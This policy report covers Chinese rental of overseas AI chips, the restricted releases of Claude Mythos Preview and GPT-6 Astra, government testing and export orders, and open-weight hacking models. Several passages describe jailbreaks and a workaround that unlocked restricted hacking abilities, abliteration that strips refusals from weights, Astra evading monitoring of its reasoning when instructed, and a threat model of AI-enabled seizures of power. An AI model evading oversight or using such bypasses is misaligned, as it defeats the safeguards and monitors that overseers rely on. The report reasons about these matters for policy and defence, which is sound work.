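ChinaTalk has modeled the effect of the rental rule itself, and estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's AI compute as of November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third, so the figure is sensitive to the method. Among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the only ones ChinaTalk counts as suitable for training the most advanced models, the rented share is about a third, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative. Epoch AI's data provide some independent support, showing about 0.7 million H100-equivalents of new capacity between January and October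 at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese.

The model measures how long the rule would delay China's frontier compute from reaching a given level. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. If the effect is proportional, a rule that stopped half of the renting would gain the United States five to six months, and one that stopped a fifth would gain it a little over two. The share stopped depends on the rule's scope, how many licences BIS approves and how much compute Chinese companies still obtain through intermediaries. This share is the largest unknown and accounts for about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

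A simpler calculation gives a shorter delay. Stopping half of the renting would remove a sixth of China's frontier compute. If the rest grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's total has, China would make up the loss in less than two months. ChinaTalk's longer delay could be right, since its estimate is for two years later and China's own supply may grow more slowly than the world's. But the length of the delay depends on how quickly China can replace the rented chips.

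Both calculations concern compute, but the delay in capability is probably shorter, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. Distillation and stolen weights can save a developer much of the compute needed for training, though the developer still needs chips to offer the model to many users. A delay of a few months would mainly help a government that had defences ready to install.

American policy on direct sales could also cancel the gain. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May would replace nearly three-quarters of the rented pool if the companies shipped them. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have replaced almost all of the pool. BIS returned those applications without a decision.

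### Objections to the controls

Chip companies and their supporters object to the lost sales. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill without measures that would harm the American AI chip industry. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October, even though it tells investors to expect no revenue from the country. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. While AI companies elsewhere are short of chips, suppliers can probably sell them the chips that Chinese customers would have used. The loss would be more serious if supply caught up with demand.

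The owners of data centres have less room to adjust, because they can't move a building in Johor to another market. In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle dropped a deal that would reportedly have let Tencent use 100,000 chips for five years, according to ChinaTalk. Dechert warns lenders that a delayed licence could reduce a data centre's income and the value of the equipment that secures its loans. A longer transition would have reduced these costs, but it would also have given Chinese companies more time to train models on the rented chips.

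Customer checks create a privacy problem even for companies with no connection to China. A data centre operator has to check who owns its clients to show that they are not Chinese, and a chip supplier may pass the results to the US government. Customers may also distrust chips that report their location, a concern the chip industry has raised about on-chip security features. Defenders of the rule can answer that it concerns ownership, type of use and amount of compute, and doesn't require anyone to read a customer's data. A timing check reveals only a rough distance. Tracking software may collect much more, so the law should state what the software may record and who may see those records.

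Critics also warn that controls push China to build its own chips. A Chinese company that loses its rented H100s has a stronger reason to buy from a domestic manufacturer, which can then spend the revenue on better designs. Supporters reply that the 2022 restrictions had already given China this incentive, and that money alone can't replace the foreign machines needed to make advanced chips. ChinaTalk observes that rented chips sit in much larger clusters than those China builds with domestic chips, so domestic chips are not yet an equal substitute for frontier training. The critics' objection is stronger over a longer period, because cutting off rentals may gain the United States some months in the late 2020s but leave it with less influence over China's chip supply in the 2030s. Neither ChinaTalk's estimate nor Scharre's projection measures that loss of influence.

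Weak enforcement is the most immediate problem. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and critics accuse its leaders of delaying action against smuggling. ChinaTalk also doubts the administration's resolve because President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned on 12 November during a scandal connected with Megaspeed. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and has not said what factors will decide them, so it could approve most of them under the rule as written.

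A modest agency could handle the task, because about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor. With Malaysian cooperation, a few inspectors could examine all three, although tenants might later spread across smaller sites. The first real test will come after the deadline of 17 February 2027, when BIS must decide which of these data centres may keep their Chinese customers and what to do about any that keep serving them without a licence.

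## The restricted releases of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Chip controls aim to slow developers abroad, so they are little help when a company at home is the first to build a dangerous capability, as happened twice in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model that could find serious software flaws and work out how to exploit them with little or no human help. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April and gave it to organisations it chose. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale in September but kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group. In both cases, a private company discovered the capability, judged how dangerous it was and decided who could use it.

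### What Anthropic found and whom it admitted

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at programming and reasoning. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

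Outsiders could not check most of these claims at first because Anthropic withheld details of unrepaired flaws that could help attackers. It described some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the description. Once Anthropic releases the full description, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the company had that text in April. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

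The first partners were eleven large organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software. The eleven included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic named no government agency among the partners, though it was discussing the model with US officials. Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and agreed to share lessons where they could. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of usage. After that, it would charge $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

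On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos Preview. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and for most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

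From August, Anthropic let business customers use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan their code without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. If a customer's software runs the model in the background and returns only a suggested repair, the customer cannot ask it for an attack.

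### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI restricted some of Astra's abilities instead of the whole model. The company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that matches safety precautions to a model's measured risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

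OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why Astra was the company's first model at that level. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model, and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

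OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards, then began releasing it on 3 September. A limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as programs that scan conversations for misuse, have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent.

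A small group of testers received the advanced abilities first. Wider access was to follow through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, which OpenAI had divided into two tiers in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence and law-enforcement bodies. In it, OpenAI also commits $1 billion in subsidised access and support, with priority for American water systems, electricity operators, local governments and small banks. OpenAI planned to extend the offer to partner countries later.

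| Date in 2026 | Developer | Who gained access | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | 11 named partners and over 40 others | Mythos Preview for defensive work |
| 2 June | Anthropic | About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview, subject to security requirements |
| 21 August | Anthropic | Business customers | Code scans by Mythos 5, without direct use of the model |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Daybreak organisations, then paying customers | Astra with limits on hacking; full abilities for a few testers |
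| 6 October | Anthropic | Security professionals who pass vetting | Three tiers of access, with models including Mythos 5.1 |

Access to Mythos-class models was initially limited to about 50 organisations. Six months later, customers on any paid plan could apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, though Anthropic still decides which applications to approve.

Both companies published more than any law required, and their restrictions cost them some sales. But they also had commercial reasons to present their models as essential to defence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales for that purpose as a critical source of revenue. The government's part in the Astra release is hard to judge. A later Fortune article (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government but declined to explain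 what that involved.

### What independent tests showed

The best public evidence on Mythos Preview from outside the company comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73 percent success rate on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a particular skill, but a real attack requires many in sequence. AISI therefore also built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network. It estimates the attack would take a human 20 hours.

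Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulation was easier than many real targets because no defenders were watching and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

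A later version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With samples this small, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time if both versions were equally capable. However, the improvement was probably real, because the later version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

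Epoch AI distinguishes an early Mythos Preview from the much stronger version that Glasswing participants received, so AISI's first results seem to have understated the capabilities of the model those participants were using. A government that tests a model only once, a few weeks before release, can accurately assess a version that differs from the one people end up using.

### What a public testing body needs

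A testing institute needs access to the final version of a model before release, with the safeguards switched off for some of the tests. If they stay on for every test, the institute learns how well the safeguards work but not what the model could do for someone who stole it or successfully jailbroke it. The institute needs access again whenever the developer substantially changes the model.

It needs specialists who can keep building harder tests. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its main hacking suite and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and the newest models had nearly perfect results on the longest tasks. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, so the suite's longest tasks would then need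 to take a person about 70 hours to be as demanding. AISI is now adding active defenders to its simulations. It has also agreed to share research with its Australian counterpart, which could spare smaller countries some of this work.

The institute also needs a budget for inference compute. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network, and results were still improving at that limit. At Anthropic's list prices, ten attempts would cost between $25,000 and $125,000, depending on the ratio of input to output tokens. Any government could afford one such test, but covering dozens of models, versions and types of danger would require a substantial budget.

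The legal basis for testing is the weakest part of the American system. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that would ask developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of early access. A classified test would determine which models qualify, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the government would receive a model before the developer's other trusted partners. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks by the time the public heard of it.

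The arrangement is voluntary. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had planned to sign a broader version in May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) calls the signed version "light-touch". Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones for an unexpected ability. Because the qualifying test is classified, outsiders will struggle to judge whether officials have set it at a sensible level.

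### The order of 12 June

Ten days after that order, the government used compulsory powers instead. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company, from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version for the general public with its hacking abilities blocked. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the export-control order unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

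The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It adds that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

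The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had trained new safeguards that it said would block the reported technique 99.9 percent of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, had tested them. Anthropic expected the safeguards to interrupt harmless programming work more often. It also made four commitments to the government, including evaluation before release, according to GovConWire. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

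The order took effect within hours because one company ran the models on computers it controlled. No government could have recalled an open-weight model that way. But such speed is dangerous without rules. The letter gave no detailed reason, and the government had published no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The company had an interest in the dispute, but its argument would also apply if a future government wanted to punish a developer for political reasons.

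### How concentrated the frontier is

No company has held the lead for long. Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the lead from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

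The group of leading developers changes much less than the ranking within it. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold their most capable hacking configurations and offer them only to vetted users. Three companies could account for all 17 changes of lead. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models in 2026 within a factor of ten of the largest training run, but these may come from fewer than 15 independent developers, since one company can train several models. A developer within a factor of ten in compute may still be months behind in a particular ability.

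The leaders also rely on many of the same suppliers. Anthropic sells Mythos Preview directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three were launch partners, as was Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes with ASML's machines. Google also develops competing models. Amazon supplied Anthropic, tested its model and was a source of the concerns that preceded the June order. Suppliers can therefore affect a developer's prospects even when they don't have the best model, and a fault or political decision at one of them could affect several developers at once.

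The market is competitive enough that no developer can be confident of a permanent monopoly, but it has too few developers to provide many independent checks. Competition may also shorten the time available for testing, because a company that expects to lose its lead in seven weeks would give up more than half of that lead in a 30-day delay.

### What could go wrong when few hold a capability

Private control creates problems even when a company acts responsibly. Anthropic decided which banks, utilities and software makers could look for weaknesses in their own systems first. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and other banks had no right to apply or appeal. A company's executives answer to its owners and customers and don't have to explain to the public why one hospital system received protection before another.

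A related danger is that some countries will be better protected than others. Anthropic's June group covered more than 15 countries, and OpenAI's subsidies went to the United States first. Fixes to shared software partly correct this, because when a partner finds a flaw in Linux or a web browser, everyone who installs the update is protected. Those fixes don't protect a national tax system or an old water plant that runs its own software. A country whose critical systems are mostly like these needs an ally willing to test its code or direct access to the models, which can end suddenly, as it did with the June order.

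A thief who copied a model's weights could bypass the restrictions on its release. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, it would have fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. This is only a suspicion, but companies take the risk seriously. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly and encrypted its checkpoints, the saved copies of a model made during training. Even if no one steals the weights, a defender with weak security can expose a restricted capability, for example if an intruder takes over an approved account.

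A government may also come to depend on the companies it oversees. It needs their models for defence and their staff for expertise, and the leading companies have direct access to the president. For example, Trump narrowed the June executive order after calls from industry, though he may have found the concern about overregulation convincing on its merits. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions on the chip trade.

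The most extreme danger is that someone uses AI to seize power. Coup plotters have so far needed many soldiers, officials, police and technicians to carry out orders, and the refusal of these people has been one of the main protections against illegal rule. AI systems that could break into networks, monitor opponents and run an administration would reduce the number of people a plotter needs. Exclusive access would increase the danger, because courts, legislators and rival companies would have no comparable AI to help them detect or resist the attempt. The plotter could be a head of government, a company executive or an employee who secretly altered a model to obey them.

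None of the published tests comes close to demonstrating such an ability. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would defeat a well-defended company network, and a state can resist in many ways that do not depend on computers. The argument depends on future systems being much more capable, on officials giving them real authority, and on a small group controlling them without effective supervision. Governments can act on the last two conditions now, whether or not systems become much more capable.

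There is also a good case for letting only a few companies hold a dangerous model. A testing body can examine three companies closely, but not thousands of people who have downloaded a model. Restricted release gave Anthropic's partners time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws before such abilities became common. A few companies can also improve their safeguards or withdraw a model, as Anthropic had to do in June. These are reasons to restrict a dangerous capability to a few companies for its first months, provided that someone outside those companies can check what they do. They don't justify protecting the same companies from competition in ordinary products, where wider access carries much less risk.

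### What governments can do about it

The most basic problem is that a government may know only what a developer tells it. Guaranteed access for a public testing body would address this. A law could require companies to submit frontier models for testing, while protecting their trade secrets and setting deadlines for the testers. It could also state what evidence would justify delaying a release, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Leadership Now Project, an American business group, goes further and wants authority to halt the release of models with catastrophic risks, according to Lau and colleagues.

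A civilian institute should control the test results and be required to report dangerous flaws to the software's developers unless an independent panel approves a delay. The executive order gives central roles to the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury (Austin and Barsky 2026). The NSA has expertise that few civilian agencies can match, but it also gathers foreign intelligence and may want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret to exploit it.

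Passing such a law in the United States will be difficult while Trump opposes binding rules. The new Congress will have 56 Democrats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them. Wiblin suggests putting money for CAISI into legislation that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. The money would pay for staff and compute but would not give CAISI a right of access.

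Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see things that pre-release tests miss, such as how staff use a new model in private and whether managers ignore warnings. The FRONTIER Act would create a version of this arrangement for the largest developers. Access to records alone may not be enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitoring of its written reasoning when researchers instructed it to, so evaluators would also have to run new experiments. The arrangement works only if evaluators can speak to the government without the company's approval and the company cannot replace them for an unwelcome finding.

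The accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House on 29 September 2026 is a partial step towards outside checks. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Competitors that might have feared accepting scrutiny alone signed it together, along with their main chip supplier. Journalists, investors and Congress can also judge the companies against a public promise.

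But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks its promise would risk embarrassment but not a fine, and the accord does not cover companies that did not sign. An auditor can also confirm that a firm followed its own procedures without showing that they were adequate. The accord is more useful as preparation for a law than as a substitute for one, since the signatories have already accepted in principle most of what a modest audit law would require.

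Rules on weight security would help under almost any forecast. A government could set minimum standards for companies whose models are found dangerous in testing, and have independent experts regularly try to break in. The standards should cover cloud providers that run the models, because every additional site gives a thief another target. Small developers of ordinary models should be exempt, since strong protection is expensive. The main limitation is that security against outsiders does not stop misuse by the people in charge. It also strengthens their exclusive control, so it needs to come with outside evaluation.

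Competition policy is better suited to regulating the terms of access to the most dangerous abilities than to spreading them quickly. A competition authority could require companies to publish their criteria for approving defenders, treat similar applicants alike and give reasons for refusals. It could also stop a cloud provider from using its control of chips or customers to favour its own models. These rules would give a regional bank or a foreign hospital a fairer chance of protection while letting developers reject applicants with weak security. The frequent changes of lead suggest that breaking up the leading developers isn't urgent.

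All of these measures give the state more information or more power, so governments also need legal limits on their own use of AI. A testing body should not pass a model to the police or the army just because it holds a copy for testing. Legislators could require agencies to get a warrant before using AI to search private data, ban them from using it against lawful political opponents, and make them keep tamper-resistant records of sensitive operations for courts and inspectors. Opposition legislators and judges should also have access to their own experts and capable models, so that people outside the executive can examine what a powerful system has done.

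## Open-weight models that catch up with the frontier

Anthropic and OpenAI can choose who uses their models, but they cannot stop another developer from building a similar one and publishing its weights. Chinese companies have done this repeatedly since early 2025, usually within months of an American company first releasing a comparable model. A government that relies on a restricted release therefore needs to estimate how long the capability will stay scarce and decide which defences to finish in that time.

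### From DeepSeek-R1 to GLM-5.3

Open-weight models took more than a year to reach the level of GPT-4, with Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek published its reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, but it rivalled the full version of o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*.

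Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in the spring of 2026, and the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it finished the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts. No model had managed this before Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, versus 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has since released the weights. Roughly four months after Mythos Preview, an ability that Anthropic had reserved for about 50 organisations was available for download in a less reliable form.

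Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai then gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Yet Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai therefore seems to have made most of this gain through post-training, without pre-training a new model.

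The leading open-weight model has kept changing. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September and claimed that it scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on a general capability index. By November, security testers were also using DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash.

### How a capability reaches new developers and users

Some followers reproduce a capability with less compute than the leader used, as DeepSeek did with V3. They benefit from publicly known methods and from knowing that the capability is possible. GLM-5.3 shows how much a company can add to a base model it already has.

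Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, saves a developer much of the trial and error behind those answers, but the developer can copy only what the stronger model outputs. The Decoder suggests this may be why Kimi K3's abilities are uneven. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Closed models usually block requests for working attacks, so a developer training on their answers would collect few examples of such attacks.

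Rented and smuggled chips give a follower the compute to use either method and to generate the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires. Chip controls can slow this work, but they have no effect on someone who downloads the finished model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it, including people who could never train one. A model with 700 billion parameters, the size eWeek gives for GLM-5.3's base, needs 700 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone take up five chips, and a user would probably need a standard server with eight. A criminal group could afford to buy or rent one. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they matched the frontier within a year.

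Most users don't need a server, because cloud companies host open models and charge by the token. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working attack in eight hours. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of human attention.

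A hosting company can watch for misuse, but nobody supervises a person running a private copy. This is why Saxe thinks open models matter more to criminals than restricted ones (*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*). The built-in safeguards offer little protection either. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. They also permanently weakened the model's refusals through "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. The altered model could still do most of its normal work.

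### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January.

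AISI measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems a data analyst might solve to problems that require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2 came out. AISI also gave each model ten runs at the simulated network attack, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.

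The table shows these results alongside CAISI's general assessment of GLM-5.2 and a later hacking index that Lee and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI describe in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, October 2025 | Average of the leading models | 3 months |
| General index, May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
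| British hacking tests, 2025 | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| British hacking tests, short tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| British hacking tests, simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| American general assessment, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

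These figures do not clearly show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shorter than in 2025, but the open models it tested had caught up only with closed models from before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that the result did not predict how soon open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Lee and Barry's longer estimate may reflect that jump or the use of different tests. Developers can also train towards public benchmarks, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

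AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The method also has a bias in the other direction, because it measures the lag from a closed model's release, when the company has usually had the capability for weeks or months. Governments could use that extra time if the company told them early enough.

### Why the lag is shorter than CNAS expected

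In his 2024 report for CNAS, Scharre expected actors without access to advanced chips to trail the frontier by two to three years. The measured lags are several times shorter. At the rate of algorithmic progress he used, a tenfold compute advantage gives the leader a 28-month lead. A four-month lag corresponds to only a 1.4-fold advantage, and a seven-month lag to a 1.8-fold advantage.

Chinese developers have much less compute than the leaders, so something else must be making up most of the difference. They still had some access to chips, as the trade in rented computing power shows. They can also copy from stronger models, which Scharre's calculation excludes by assuming that a follower trains its own model from scratch with a fixed budget. Much of the improvement in 2025 also came from post-training, which was easier for followers to imitate because it at first cost far less than building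 a much larger base model.

Scharre's estimate could still be roughly right for a country or company with no modern chips and no access to other developers' models or research. But a country or company without modern chips can now download GLM-5.3. Once one well-equipped developer publishes its weights, almost everyone else is only as far behind the frontier as that developer. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a capability only if they slow the best developer that is willing to publish its weights.

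### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Fasano and colleagues announced on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their best evidence comes from ExploitBench, whose tasks use known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. GLM-5.3 also took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks on a private Anthropic test that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed completely. Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

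Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended restricted releases, so it had a reason to stress the resemblance. Other tests show GLM-5.3 further behind. Lee and Barry's index puts it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, tested the model on 13 scenarios that require many dependent steps. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

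Irregular also found that in about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined on finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 had partly relied on code it remembered from training. Some of the flaws it appeared to discover in these tests may therefore have been recalled. Such memory is still useful for attacking widely used programs, but the model would be less effective against a company's private software.

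GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at one important skill, building attacks from known browser flaws, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. It has not shown the same ability to carry out a long attack from beginning to end. The comparison also uses Mythos Preview's first test results, which the model later improved on, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

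### What a fixed capability costs

Even after a model's weights are public, its capabilities spread further as they become cheaper to use. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of about 280-fold, or 19-fold a year. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance, with a median of 50-fold.

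These are prices per token, while a buyer or an attacker cares about the cost of finishing a job:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a new model costs a tenth as much per token as an older one but generates four times as many tokens to reach an answer. If it succeeds equally often, each completed task costs 40 percent as much as before. If it succeeds half as often, each completed task costs 80 percent as much. Reasoning models widen the gap between savings per token and savings per task because they generate many tokens before they answer.

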